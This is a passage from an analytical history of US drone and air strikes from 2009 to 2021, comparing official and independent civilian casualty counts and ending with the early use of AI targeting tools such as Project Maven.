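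The results in Pakistan met that standard. The Bureau recorded only three civilian casualties there between the end of 2012 and mid-2016. Two were al-Qaeda hostages, Warren Weinstein, an American, and Giovanni Lo Porto, an Italian. In January 2015 the CIA destroyed the house they were in without knowing they were there.

In Yemen, a strike on 9 June 2013, 17 days after the speech, killed a ten-year-old boy. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism noted that the CIA later secretly briefed Congress on his death. That December, a drone hit a convoy of about 60 wedding guests near Rada. *Drone Case Study* (2020), from PKSOI, a US Army institute that studies peacekeeping, reports that provincial officials gave the families money and assault rifles, a traditional gesture of apology.

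In *Rethinking the Drone War* (2016), Lewis and Vavrichek calculated from the Bureau's data that the share of American operations in Yemen that killed civilians rose from about 10 per cent in 2012 to about 20 per cent in the first half of 2014. There were few operations each year, so one or two incidents could change the rate considerably. But the rate stayed well above 5 per cent and rose after the rule came in.

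### The official total

In July 2016 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, published the administration's first overall count in its *Summary of Information Regarding U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities* (2016). The summary reported that 473 strikes between 20 January 2009 and 31 December 2015 had killed 2,372 to 2,581 combatants and 64 to 116 non-combatants. It gave no breakdown by year, country or strike. Long War Journal's *US government releases data on ‘counterterrorism strikes outside areas of active hostilities’* (2016) reported that the total covered crewed aircraft and special forces raids as well as drones, probably in Pakistan, Yemen, Somalia and Libya.

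ODNI acknowledged that outside estimates of civilian deaths for the same period ranged from just over 200 to just over 900. It explained the gap by saying that the government had secret intelligence showing that some people others counted as civilians belonged to armed groups, and that it could combine video, intercepts and informants' reports from before and after a strike. It also said that terrorist groups planted false reports in the local media that outsiders relied on.

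### How the outsiders counted

The three best-known databases all started from press reports. New America, a Washington think tank, used a fixed list of news agencies, newspapers and broadcasters it considered reliable. It sorted the dead into civilians, militants and "unknown". The Long War Journal added information from its own contacts, and its civilian totals were generally the lowest. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism used a wider range of material, including court papers and leaked documents, and sent researchers to interview villagers. It gave a minimum and a maximum for each strike and thought the minimum was usually closer to the truth.

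Lewis and Vavrichek compared estimates of civilian deaths in Pakistan from 2004 to 2013, including one that the Pakistani government gave to a United Nations investigator.

| Source | Civilian deaths |
|---|---|
| New America, confirmed civilians only | at least 258 |
| New America, counting "unknown" as civilians | at least 456 |
| Bureau of Investigative Journalism | 416 to 951 |
| Pakistani government | 400 to 600 |

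New America's minimum count of civilian deaths is 258 without the 198 people it listed as "unknown", which is 158 below the Bureau's, and 456 with them, which is 40 above. Lewis and Vavrichek count the unknowns as civilians because the law presumes that people are civilians in cases of doubt. Just Security's *New study may explode some myths about drones*, a review of the Pakistan research when Lewis first published it, objects that this presumption limits whom soldiers may attack but does not make it likely that all 198 were civilians. The objection is sound, and New America's two figures are best read as the ends of a range. If half the unknowns were civilians, the minimum would be 357.

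The close agreement between the other figures is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the databases relied on many of the same news stories and few reporters could reach the tribal areas. International Crisis Group's *Drones* warns that the sources behind the counts, including Pakistani officials and soldiers, had an interest in reporting too many civilian deaths or too few.

Field visits are a better check, though they covered few strikes. The Bureau's researchers found that 12 strikes had killed 57 civilians. Associated Press reporters found that ten strikes had killed 56 civilians and 138 militants, so civilians made up 29 per cent of the dead.

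### Were all the men combatants?

In May 2012 the New York Times reported a simpler reason for the low official figures. Several officials said the government counted every man of fighting age killed in a strike area as a combatant unless intelligence later proved him innocent. Officials reasoned that men in an area of known terrorist activity, or with a senior al-Qaeda member, were probably up to no good.

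If the government did count this way, its civilian total would have left out the civilians killed at Datta Khel, because they were all adult men. Many entries in the leaked CIA records identify the dead only as "other militants" or "foreign fighters", which suggests that analysts often did not know whom they had killed. Richard Armitage, a former deputy secretary of state, complained about accounts that listed a dozen dead insurgents. "They could be insurgents, they could be cooks," he said.

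The administration eventually denied the report. In a footnote to its 2016 release, ODNI said that men of military age may be non-combatants and that the government does not treat everyone near a target as a combatant. ODNI also said that its range includes people whom analysts had too little evidence to call combatants. The report and the denial may both be accurate, since the release also says that the review methods had changed over the years. The footnote rules out a blanket rule in 2016 but does not specify how much evidence analysts needed to call a man a combatant, which matters more to the count.

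Lewis and Vavrichek think that undercounting was likely even without such a rule, because forces that mistake civilians for militants report them as dead militants. In July 2008 American aircraft attacked a group of people in Deh Bala, eastern Afghanistan, and a military spokesman said that the strike had harmed only combatants. Local people identified the bodies and found that the dead were villagers who had been walking to a wedding. A later American inquiry confirmed dozens of civilian casualties. Troops could often inspect strike sites in Afghanistan, but rarely in Pakistan or Yemen.

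### The undercount factor, 2009 to 2015

On the day of ODNI's release, Serle (2016) published the Bureau's count of 380 to 801 civilian deaths over the same seven years. Because both this count and the official one are ranges, the undercount factor is also a range.

| Independent count | Divided by 116 (official maximum) | Divided by 64 (official minimum) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest outside estimate, just over 200 | 1.7 | 3.1 |
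| Bureau minimum, 380 | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| Bureau maximum, 801 | 6.9 | 12.5 |
| Highest outside estimate, just over 900 | 7.8 | 14.1 |

The Bureau's headline figure of six comes from dividing its minimum by the official minimum. If the Bureau's minimum is its best estimate, as it believed, the factor is between 3.3 and 5.9. The official count probably includes Libya, which the Bureau's does not, so the true factor may be a little higher.

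A list of named victims supports the view that the government substantially undercounted civilian deaths. The Bureau had named 213 civilians killed in Pakistan alone under Obama, 1.8 times the government's maximum for all countries combined. Some of the 213 may have been militants whose relatives called them civilians, but the official maximum could be right only if nearly half were.

The civilian deaths in two attacks nearly equal the official minimum of 64 for all 473 strikes. In December 2009 American missiles hit a camp at al-Majala in Yemen, and Yemeni members of parliament who visited found the remains of a settlement of poor families. A later investigation put the civilian dead at 41, half of them children. At Datta Khel, more than half of the 42 dead, or at least 22, were civilians. Together the two attacks killed at least 63 civilians, so if the total was 64, the other 471 strikes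 killed at most one more.

The government may also have missed some deaths altogether. Serle noted that the two sides nearly agreed on the minimum number of people killed, 2,436 by the official count and 2,753 by the Bureau's. The official minimum is 317 lower overall and 316 lower for civilians, so the two totals for combatants are almost identical. If officials had simply relabelled civilians as combatants, their combatant total should be some 300 higher than the Bureau's. The close match is partly luck, because each total adds up hundreds of uncertain reports, but it suggests that mislabelling was not the only problem.

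ODNI's *Summary of 2016 Information Regarding United States Counterterrorism Strikes* (2017) reported 53 strikes and one non-combatant death in 2016. The Bureau counted 49 strikes and four to six civilian deaths, which is four to six times ODNI's figure, though both counts are very small.

### Drones against crewed aircraft

None of these figures shows whether drones were safer than other aircraft. CNA analyst Larry Lewis used classified records to compare them in a study of air attacks in Afghanistan from mid-2010 to mid-2011, which he did for a Pentagon unit that draws lessons from operations. He found that drone attacks were about ten times as likely as attacks by crewed aircraft to cause civilian casualties. When an attack did harm civilians, the average number of casualties was about the same for both.

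The Guardian reported this as drones causing ten times more civilian casualties, which is a different claim. If crewed aircraft attack 2,000 times and harm civilians in 20 of those attacks, while drones attack 200 times and also harm civilians in 20, drones are ten times riskier per attack, but the number of harmful attacks is the same. Lewis explained the distinction to the geographer Derek Gregory, who published it in *Playing a blinder* (Geographical Imaginations).

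Lewis blamed the way people used drones. Crews and video analysts had too little training in telling civilians from fighters and in waiting before an attack. Information passed between people in several places, and sometimes one of them knew something that would have stopped the attack. The crews also saw little beyond the immediate target. Small missiles made this worse because the first did not always destroy the target, and by the second shot people had often come to help.

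Several of these failures occurred together in an attack in Uruzgan province on 21 February 2010. A Predator crew in Nevada watched two vehicles, and later a third, for three and a half hours because they suspected an attack on American special forces nearby. Analysts in Florida, trained to interpret the video, reported seeing children. The crew passed this on to the troops as "teenagers" and later as "military-aged males". The crew also told the troops that the analysts had seen two weapons in one vehicle, but the analysts had not reported this. The analysts' own messages went to a headquarters in Kandahar as text that the troops could not read.

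By the time helicopters attacked, the vehicles were about 12 kilometres from the troops. The pilots stopped firing when they saw people in the bright clothes that Afghan women wear. Estimates of civilian deaths range from 15 to 23. Hours of watching had made the mistake worse, because the drone crew had decided early on what they were seeing and interpreted each new detail to fit.

The comparison covers one country and one year, and Lewis told Gregory he would not expect exactly the same ratio elsewhere. The data are still secret, so outsiders cannot check how Lewis defined an attack or whether drones had harder targets, such as men in villages rather than gunmen firing at troops in open country.

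Lewis and Vavrichek tried a similar comparison with the Bureau's public data for Yemen. In that data, 19 of 69 confirmed drone strikes killed civilians (27.5 per cent), compared with 8 of 107 other operations (7.5 per cent). This evidence is weaker because many of the "other" operations may also have been drone strikes, and because strikes that kill civilians attract more reporters, who are then more likely to confirm that a drone was responsible. One attack also seems to have been wrongly counted as a drone strike. It killed 44 civilians, and the other group has only 28 civilian deaths in total, so it must be in the drone group. It was almost certainly al-Majala, which the United States attacked with cruise missiles. Removing it lowers the drone rate to 26 per cent and the deaths per harmful strike from 6.5 to 4.4.

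Using only official figures, Council on Foreign Relations analysts argued that drone strikes outside war zones were far less precise than crewed strikes in Iraq and Syria. They estimated 0.19 civilian casualties per drone strike. But Khan later showed that the official count for Iraq and Syria was much too low, so the comparison probably makes crewed strikes look more precise than they were.

### The case for drones

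Avery Plaw, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts, thought drone strikes in Pakistan's tribal areas should be compared with Pakistani army offensives, which he saw as often the likely alternative, rather than with strikes by crewed jets. In 2012 the New York Times reported his comparison, in which civilians made up 46 per cent of those killed in the army's ground operations. Four studies of the drone campaign put the share between 4 and 20 per cent. The lowest figure came from a database that Plaw had built with Matthew Fricker and Brian Glyn Williams.

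The later data support him on this point. Civilians made up 2 to 5 per cent of the dead by ODNI's count and 14 per cent by the Bureau's minimum figures. Dividing the Bureau's highest civilian figure by its lowest total, which exaggerates the share, gives 29 per cent, the same as in the ten strikes that the Associated Press visited. All are well below the army figure of 46 per cent. That figure is no more reliable than the others, since it comes from the same closed districts, but it would have to be very wrong to reverse the result.

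The comparison leaves out that many strikes may not have replaced any other attack. An army does not mount an offensive against every vehicle a drone could hit, and a cheap weapon that puts no pilot at risk makes it easier to attack. For those strikes, the alternative was to keep watching the target, try to capture them or leave them alone, so every civilian death was an additional one.

Plaw also wrote that minimising civilian casualties "is what drone strikes do". Lewis and Vavrichek reply that this confuses the aircraft with how people use it, and the record in Pakistan supports them. By the Bureau's data, 64 per cent of strikes before 2008 killed civilians. The rate fell to 34 per cent in 2008 and 2009 and to about 13 per cent from 2010 on. The drones and missiles did not change nearly enough to explain this fall.

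Policy changes are a better explanation, though the sources credit different ones. The Bureau reported that the CIA changed how it chose targets after a strike on 23 August 2010 killed at least seven women and children. Brookings' *Biden can reduce civilian casualties during US drone strikes* credits the near-certainty standard, which it says Obama adopted in 2011, two years before announcing it. The rate had already fallen by 2011, so the standard can explain only the later part of the decline. The CIA also carried out fewer strikes after 2010, and may have stopped carrying out the riskiest ones.

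*Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), which Lewis wrote for JCOA, the Pentagon's lessons unit, says that from 2009 commanders in Afghanistan tracked civilian casualties, changed their guidance and improved training. Civilian casualties caused by international forces fell, with no apparent harm to the mission or to the troops' safety. Reliable numbers did not exist before 2009, the eighth year of the war.

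Christine Fair, a Georgetown University specialist on Pakistan who considered drones the "least inhumane tool we have", urged the CIA to publish the results of its strikes, and even video, because nobody would believe its claims otherwise. Obama's order required only yearly totals. President Trump cancelled that requirement in March 2019, after two years of sharply increased American strikes in Yemen and Somalia.

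## 2014 to 2021: the air war against Islamic State and the Kabul strike

In August 2014 the United States began bombing the Islamic State, the jihadist group that had seized much of northern Iraq and eastern Syria. By late 2017 the American-led coalition had launched about 27,000 air strikes, almost all with guided weapons, while Iraqi, Kurdish and Syrian forces did most of the fighting on the ground. In a 2016 speech that Democracy Now! (2021) replayed, Obama called it the most precise air campaign in history and credited "our extraordinary technology". Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, who commanded the coalition in 2016 and 2017, challenged anyone to find a more precise air campaign in the history of warfare.

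The coalition's own figures supported the claim. By November 2017 it had accepted that 89 of its more than 14,000 strikes in Iraq, or about one in 157, had killed a total of 466 civilians. In Kosovo, Human Rights Watch had found about one incident with civilian deaths for every hundred strike sorties. If the Iraqi figure was right, the coalition had killed civilians less often than NATO had, even though it was fighting in crowded towns.

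### Surveying 103 strikes

Most outside investigators start from a report that civilians have died. They can establish what happened at one house, but they cannot work out how often strikes kill civilians, because few people report the strikes that killed only fighters or nobody. The journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal instead tried to find every air strike in a few places. They published their findings in The New York Times Magazine in November 2017, after 18 months of work.

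They chose three areas of Nineveh province that Iraqi forces had recently retaken. One was Aden, a densely built neighbourhood of East Mosul, and the others were the centres of Qayyarah, a town south of the city, and Shura, a small settlement. Khan told Democracy Now! (2017) that Shura was probably typical of the places the Islamic State held.

In an interview for Airwars' *Counting the Uncounted* (2017), the two said they went street by street, first with a local blacksmith and later with police officers, changing guides to reduce bias. Satellite images from before and after the bombing helped them date the damage and find buildings they had missed. They left out houses that local people had demolished in revenge after the Islamic State fled. They interviewed hundreds of witnesses, dug in the rubble for bomb fragments and signs that fighters had used the building, and checked each reported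 death with local officials. They visited nearly 150 sites, according to Common Dreams (2017), and included 103 strikes in the sample.

The Iraqi air force was bombing the same places, so Khan and Gopal also had to work out who had carried out each strike. Khan visited the coalition's air operations centre in Qatar, and the coalition compared the coordinates of the strikes with its logs. More than a month before publication, the journalists sent it details of every deadly strike within 360 metres of a strike in the logs, including victims' names, photographs and contacts for witnesses. The coalition answered other questions but did not respond to these allegations.

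About one strike in five had killed civilians, 31 times the official rate. The rate was about the same for the whole sample as for the strikes identified as the coalition's, though Khan had expected the Iraqi air force to do far worse than the coalition. The 103 strikes killed 75 civilians, and the coalition had acknowledged none of those deaths. It listed about 450 strikes in the whole district around Qayyarah but had reported civilian deaths in only two, and it later changed one of those to an injury.

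The factor of 31 compares the share of strikes that killed anyone. The gap in deaths per strike is smaller, a factor of 22 (0.73 in the sample and 0.033 in the official figures). Attribution is a weak point, since only 21 of the 75 people died in strikes within 50 metres of one in the coalition's logs. But even if those 21 were the coalition's only victims and it had carried out all 103 strikes, its rate would be 0.2 deaths per strike, six times the official one.

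### From three towns to a country

With a sample of 103 strikes, sampling error alone means the true share that killed civilians could be anywhere from about 12 to 28 per cent. The actual margin is wider because strikes in the same town tend to have similar results. Even 12 per cent would be 19 times the official rate.

A bigger doubt is whether the three places resembled the rest of Iraq. The coalition bombed desert roads, oil sites and trenches too, where civilians were less likely to be nearby. A house-to-house survey could also miss strikes on fields or vehicles that killed no civilians. For both reasons, one in five is probably too high for the whole country. If only a quarter of the coalition's strikes hit places like these and the rest killed no civilians, the national rate would be one in 20, still eight times the official figure.

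Other features of the sample probably made the rate too low. It left out west Mosul, which suffered some of the worst damage, and every strike after December 2016, when the Obama administration let more commanders near the front approve strikes. Gopal pointed out that the main tribe in the area, the Jibburis, had long worked with American forces, so the coalition had better informants there than in Anbar, the province to the south-west. The families of Islamic State members had fled or were in camps, and nobody reported their children's deaths. Most people had also left Shura before the heaviest bombing.

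The survey is strong evidence that the official rate was many times too low in the three places sampled, and the rate was very probably too low for Iraq as a whole. Applying the survey's results to all 14,000 strikes would give 2,800 deadly strikes and about 10,000 deaths, but a sample from three places cannot support a national total.

### The Razzo house

Khan and Gopal built their article around one family because the coalition had had ample opportunity to get the strike on their homes right. In September 2015 bombs destroyed the Mosul home of Basim Razzo, an engineer, and his brother's house next door, killing Razzo's wife, daughter, brother and nephew. The coalition had planned the strike in advance and believed the houses were an Islamic State headquarters, a type of target that required especially strong evidence.

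Khan obtained the coalition's internal report and described it in NPR's *'New York Times' Reporter On The Investigation Into U.S. Airstrikes In Iraq* (2017). Drones had filmed the houses for a total of 95 minutes, in 15-minute stretches, usually in the afternoon. Analysts saw no women or children, but few people in Mosul go outside in the afternoon heat, and many women rarely left home under the Islamic State. The analysts saw men open a gate to let in a car and noted nothing out of the ordinary. They added that Islamic State fighters do not openly carry weapons. By that reasoning, the ordinary scene did not contradict the intelligence, and the family could have done almost nothing on camera to prevent the strike.

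The coalition posted a video of the strike on YouTube, describing it as the destruction of a car-bomb factory, and counted the four dead as Islamic State members. Razzo spoke fluent English, had the coordinates and the video, and took a written report to the American embassy in Baghdad. The coalition still took about a year and a half to admit its mistake, and did so after pressure from the two journalists. An American military lawyer then offered Razzo $15,000 for the deaths of his wife and daughter, which he refused.

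Gaps in the coalition's logs also hindered other families. Officers in Qatar told Khan they knew exactly where their weapons landed. But for some places she asked about, the coalition said its nearest strike was up to 600 metres away, and she then found coalition video of bombs hitting those places.

Staff at the centre did not always know what aircraft were doing, even at the time. In March 2019 an American jet bombed a crowd near Baghuz in Syria, and an analyst in Qatar watching drone video typed "Who dropped that?" About 70 people probably died, dozens of them civilians, according to GIJN's *How the NYT's Pulitzer-Winning Series Exposed Civilian Deaths in the Air War* (2022).

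### The Pentagon's casualty files

After reading the report on the Razzo strike, Khan asked the Pentagon for the rest of its assessments under the Freedom of Information Act. In June 2018 lawyers from the Reporters Committee, a press-freedom group, sued on her behalf. According to the group (Reporters Committee 2022), the records she analysed run to more than 5,400 pages. They include the 1,311 assessments she used for her 2021 investigation. Khan told Democracy Now! that the military had made about 2,800 assessments for Iraq and Syria and accepted about 340, or roughly one in eight. It had published fewer than 20 of them before she began asking.

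Many of the mistaken identifications began with confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for existing beliefs. A military source told Khan that once several offices had vetted a building as a target, people found it very hard to see the building as anything else.

In March 2016, American planners were preparing to bomb a supposed chemical weapons site in Mosul. Everyone who reviewed the video saw ten children near the site. The military classified the children as "transients", people passing through, and decided to attack at night, when they would not be playing outside. An official from USAID, the American aid agency, objected that the children might live there, and they did. The strike killed at least 21 members of one extended family. After a video of relatives collecting the bodies appeared online, the coalition reviewed the strike and concluded that its staff had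 taken more precautions than necessary.

More often, analysts saw nobody. They relied on assumptions about when people would be at home or outdoors, and GIJN reports that they paid little attention to Ramadan, the midday heat or Islamic State orders that forced civilians to move.

The reviews after the strikes had similar weaknesses. Reviewers dropped a report of about 30 deaths in Siha, a neighbourhood of Mosul, because they could not find the neighbourhood on a map, although Google Maps listed it as "Sihah". They searched for Al-Bab Al-Gharbi as two separate places and found neither. They also found insufficient evidence for reports that a strike on an electricity substation in Mosul had killed civilians, though videos of maimed children were online. Khan and Gopal put the death toll from that strike at 18.

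A visit or a few interviews could have corrected many of these mistakes, but in Khan's files investigators almost never made them. The Intercept (2020) described another study of American military investigations, in which investigators had interviewed civilian witnesses in 21.5 per cent of cases. It also cited an unpublished Pentagon study of Afghanistan, which found that the first damage assessments from the air had missed civilian casualties in 90 per cent of the cases examined. (The researchers presumably chose cases in which someone later found casualties, so this does not mean that nine strikes in ten killed unseen civilians.)

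It is particularly hard to tell from overhead video who the dead were. In July 2016 American special operations forces reported killing 85 Islamic State fighters near the village of Tokhar in northern Syria. The Pentagon later accepted that between seven and 24 civilians had also died. Khan went there and concluded, after months of checking, that the strikes had killed at least 120 civilians, five to 17 times the official figure. The Pentagon's counts of fighters and civilians add up to between 92 and 109 deaths, not far below Khan's total, so the two sides disagreed less about how many people had died than about who they were.

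None of the records Khan obtained included a finding of wrongdoing or disciplinary action. One reason is that reviewers judged whether the people involved had followed the chain of command and been reasonably certain of their target, and a strike could meet that standard and still kill a family. Units also sometimes investigated their own strikes. Many of the mistakes were probably honest, and punishing individuals might have fixed little. But the military also rarely studied the cases for lessons, so the same errors recurred for years.

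### Mosul and Raqqa

On 17 March 2017 a coalition bomb brought down a building in west Mosul where civilians were sheltering. Early reports put the death toll at 150 to 500, though The New Arab found that a series of strikes had hit the area and flattened at least two buildings. Townsend said there was "a fair chance that we did it". In May the military published its investigation, acknowledging 105 civilian deaths and listing another 36 people as unaccounted for. It said that a 500-pound guided bomb aimed at two snipers had set off explosives that the Islamic State had placed in the building.

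According to The Intercept, American and Iraqi forces had watched the building closely without realising that civilians were inside. Investigators had to visit the site to find the bodies on the lower floors, and talk to relatives to identify them. The military almost never did this elsewhere. If the 36 missing people died, the official total would be 141, close to the lowest of the early reports. Official and outside counts seldom agreed so closely. The bomb probably accounts for more than a fifth of the 466 deaths that the coalition had accepted in Iraq by November.

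The battle for Raqqa, the Islamic State's capital in Syria, lasted from June to October 2017. Amnesty International and Airwars jointly investigated the deaths on the ground, collecting 1,000 names and verifying 641 deaths, according to *Military's Bloody Battle for Raqqa Seen as ‘Cautionary Tale’* (2022). Airwars gave the total as at least 1,600. RAND, which studied the battle at the Pentagon's request, treated 1,600 as a high estimate in its 2022 report.

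| Raqqa, 2017 | Civilian deaths | Undercount factor (divided by 178) |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition, April 2019 | 159 | |
| Coalition, later total | 178 | |
| Amnesty and Airwars, verified on the ground | 641 | 3.6 |
| Outside groups, identified victims in RAND's account | 744 | 4.2 |
| Amnesty and Airwars, names collected | 1,000 | 5.6 |
| Amnesty and Airwars, full estimate | 1,600 | 9.0 |

Lolita Baldor of the Associated Press gives 774 identified victims, but Al-Monitor (2022) and RAND's own summary both give 744, so 774 is probably an error. The figure of 1,600 includes people known only from local reports, some of whom may have died from other causes. The lower figures leave out people who had no one left to name them. The official count therefore probably captured no more than a quarter of the deaths.

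RAND's researchers interviewed more than 80 people, from commanders and pilots to aid workers, and read strike logs and casualty assessments. The summary, which the activist group Raqqa Is Being Slaughtered Silently republished, called the battle a "perfect storm" of strategic and operational problems. The researchers blamed poor intelligence, conditions on the ground and the plan for the battle. Surrounding the city and relying on air power to protect coalition troops probably increased civilian harm, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and allies didn’t do enough to lessen civilian casualties*. Gopal had made the same criticism of Mosul, where civilians had no safe way out.

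The researchers also found that planners had concentrated on the risk of each strike and largely ignored the strikes' combined effect on the city. By the end, between 60 and 80 per cent of the city was uninhabitable. Rules of engagement that cap the expected deaths in one attack don't cap the number of attacks. Planners may reasonably approve a strike with 0.1 expected civilian deaths, but 10,000 such strikes would kill about 1,000 people.

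RAND found that the Pentagon had followed its own policies, which "go beyond the law of war" (quoted in Military Times, 2022), and did not accuse the coalition of breaking that law.

### What outsiders lacked, and what they supplied

In September 2017 Townsend argued in Foreign Policy that reports of civilian casualties in the war were vastly inflated. American officials often also say that outsiders lack the military's intelligence, as ODNI did about drone strikes. An opinion article in The New Arab lists "access to classified intelligence" among the stock phrases that follow reports of civilian deaths.

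This reply is somewhat persuasive when the dispute is over whether a dead man was a fighter, but much less so when the dead are children. At the sites Khan visited, strikes had killed or injured children in 62 per cent of cases, while the military's documents identified child casualties in only 27 per cent. Her sites may not be typical of all the files, but secret intercepts cannot explain a gap that large. In the Razzo case the secret intelligence was wrong, and the family could not challenge evidence they had never seen.

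Outsiders also supplied much of the material for the official count. According to Airwars, its reports were the original source for hundreds of the allegations US Central Command investigated in the war against the Islamic State. Gopal said the coalition gave more weight to its own crews' reports and tended to discount the rest. The official toll for Raqqa rose by only 19 after the Amnesty and Airwars study came out. Still, some cases would never have reached reviewers without outside groups, so the undercount factor understates how many deaths the military would have missed using only its own records.

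Congress has since required the Pentagon's annual casualty report to describe the general reasons why its assessments differ from those of non-governmental organisations. Because these reasons are general, they are hard to check. In a 2023 press release rejecting one allegation from Syria, the military said that a raid had killed "legitimate military targets" and no civilians.

### Kabul, 29 August 2021

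The last American drone strike of the war in Afghanistan came three days after a suicide bomber at Kabul airport had killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans. Intelligence indicated that the Islamic State's Afghan branch was using a compound about six kilometres from the airport to plan another attack that would involve a white vehicle. As many as six Reaper drones followed a white Toyota Corolla around the city for eight hours, Romo (2021) reported for NPR. The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation. Analysts thought he was handling bomb parts when he collected a laptop for his boss and loaded canisters of water to take home. A Hellfire missile hit the car in his family's courtyard, killing Ahmadi, two other men and seven children.

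Central Command said "significant secondary explosions" showed that the car had held a substantial amount of explosives. On 1 September General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that the military thought it had followed its procedures and that "it was a righteous strike", Fox News reported.

Ahmadi's colleagues told reporters at The New York Times that he filled water canisters at the office. When the reporters asked for pictures of the canisters, they learned that the office had security-camera footage from the day of the strike. Their article appeared that month, and on 17 September General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of Central Command, called the strike "a tragic mistake". The Pentagon still defended the choice of target for a time, because Ahmadi had parked next to what it called an Islamic State safe house. The reporters then showed that this was a family home.

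Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved. The Pentagon's summary of his findings, *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), attributes the strike to execution errors, confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. Said did not question the original intelligence. According to Janes, he told reporters that the mistake was in linking it to "that house, and that car". McKenzie had cited more than 60 pieces of intelligence, but these pointed to an imminent attack and did not identify Ahmadi. White Corollas are among the most common cars in Kabul. As in Uruzgan in 2010, the crews watched for hours and fitted each new detail to what they already believed. The Washington Times (2021) reported that a child was visible on the video minutes before the strike and that nobody acted on it.

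Said found no violation of the law of war and no misconduct or negligence, and recommended no disciplinary action, according to Dawn's *US watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike that killed 10* (2021). The summary stresses that the people who ordered the strike feared an attack at any moment and had little time. That is a reasonable defence of the crew but a weaker one of Milley, who spoke three days later, when reports of dead children were already public.

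Officials called the Kabul strike an unusual and tragic error, but its causes were the same as those in Khan's files. It was unusual mainly because it happened in a capital city full of reporters, at the home of a man whose office had cameras. There was no such evidence for most of the people who died in Iraq and Syria. In May 2022, a man whose daughter had died in the Kabul strike wrote to Khan that he was still in the city and had received no compensation. Khan's reporting drew attention to how the military assessed casualties, and that August the Pentagon published a plan to reduce civilian harm, but later cut the plan back.

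## 2017 to 2025: the first AI targeting aids, in Somalia and Gaza

After the Kabul strike, a member of the Pentagon's Project Maven team wrote on LinkedIn that the ten civilians it killed "would have been alive" if the military had put AI on its drone cameras sooner. He blamed Google, whose employees had protested against the company's work on Maven in 2018. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's history of Maven, quotes the post and notes that the programme had no part in the strike.

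The claim is partly plausible, because software that marks every person in the frame might have drawn attention to the child in the video. But software that recognises people and cars cannot correct a mistaken belief about what a person is doing, such as the analysts' belief that the driver was handling explosives.

### From video to target

Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work set up Project Maven in April 2017 with a memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). He asked for algorithms that would detect and classify objects in drone video and alert analysts to them, first for the war against the Islamic State. He promised less strain on analysts, more usable intelligence and better decisions, but the memo did not mention civilians. A review of Manson's book in Inside Story, an Australian magazine, concludes that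 the team mainly wanted to save soldiers' lives and gave civilian casualties little attention.

Maven's developers trained their software on thousands of hours of recorded drone video in which people had labelled the objects. On a live feed, the software draws a box around each object it recognises, labels it as a person, vehicle or type of building, and tracks it from frame to frame. A Navy program called Minotaur then works out the object's coordinates and puts it on a map. Analysts used to do this by hand, according to Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017). They still correct wrong labels, which helps retrain the software.

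The Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, combines drone video, satellite images and other intelligence on one screen. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how soldiers use the system's detections to choose targets, send each request up the chain of command for approval and file the battle damage assessment afterwards.

Some AI decision-support systems also score people or buildings. Developers give the software examples of known militants, and it finds common patterns in their phone use, movements and contacts. It then rates other people by how closely they match, and officers pick a cut-off above which someone becomes a possible target. Scoring is much riskier than labelling vehicles in video, because an analyst can often see that the software has mistaken a shed for a vehicle but can't tell from an image whether a man belongs to an armed group.

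A person then approves the target, sometimes very quickly. Probasco reports that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven and about 20 people, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. Army leaders hope for 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour. If all 20 people did nothing else, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. An officer told Manson what approving the algorithm's conclusions was like: "Accept. Accept. Accept." The comparison with 2003 measures efficiency, not whether strikes killed their intended targets, and in that war 50 hurried strikes on Iraqi leaders killed none of them.

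### The promise and the first tests

The people who promised that AI would spare civilians were mostly those who built or sold it. A leading Maven team member told Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human". In 2026 a Palantir spokesperson called Maven's technology critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". A Google engineer who had opposed the company's Maven contract complained to Manson that people always said AI would save lives but "don't really specify how". Lewis and Ilachinski, the CNA analysts, had made a more careful case in 2022, proposing software designed to protect civilians, for example by warning a crew that people had entered the target area.

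In December 2017 Government Executive reported that Maven had correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60 per cent of the time in the first days of a trial in the Middle East. After a little over a week and several updates, it was correct about 80 per cent of the time. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who oversaw the project, said the trial area had more scrub, fewer buildings and different animals than the training video.

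The Pentagon also introduced Maven that month at Baledogle, an air base in Somalia. According to Kraus, the special operations troops there found the software useless and disconnected it. They later found that it sometimes helped them spot people and vehicles, though more than half its detections were wrong. Manson's book puts the accuracy of the first models in unfamiliar terrain below 30 per cent, and at times below 10.

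These figures may all be correct, because they can measure different things. Suppose 100 vehicles pass the camera and the software correctly labels 80 of them. If it also labels 120 bushes, shadows and animals as vehicles, only 80 of its 200 alerts, or 40 per cent, are right. Officials who quoted 80 per cent to the press did not say whether they meant the share of vehicles detected or the share of alerts that were right.

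Even a correct detection can lead to a mistaken attack. In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State's leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, near Barisha in Syria. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), citing Manson's book, reports that Maven picked out a vehicle the human observers had missed and that the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men and tore an arm off a third, Barakat, who told NPR that they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. If his account is true, Maven was right that there was a vehicle, but detecting it endangered the men inside because nobody established who they were.

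### Somalia: from zero deaths to five

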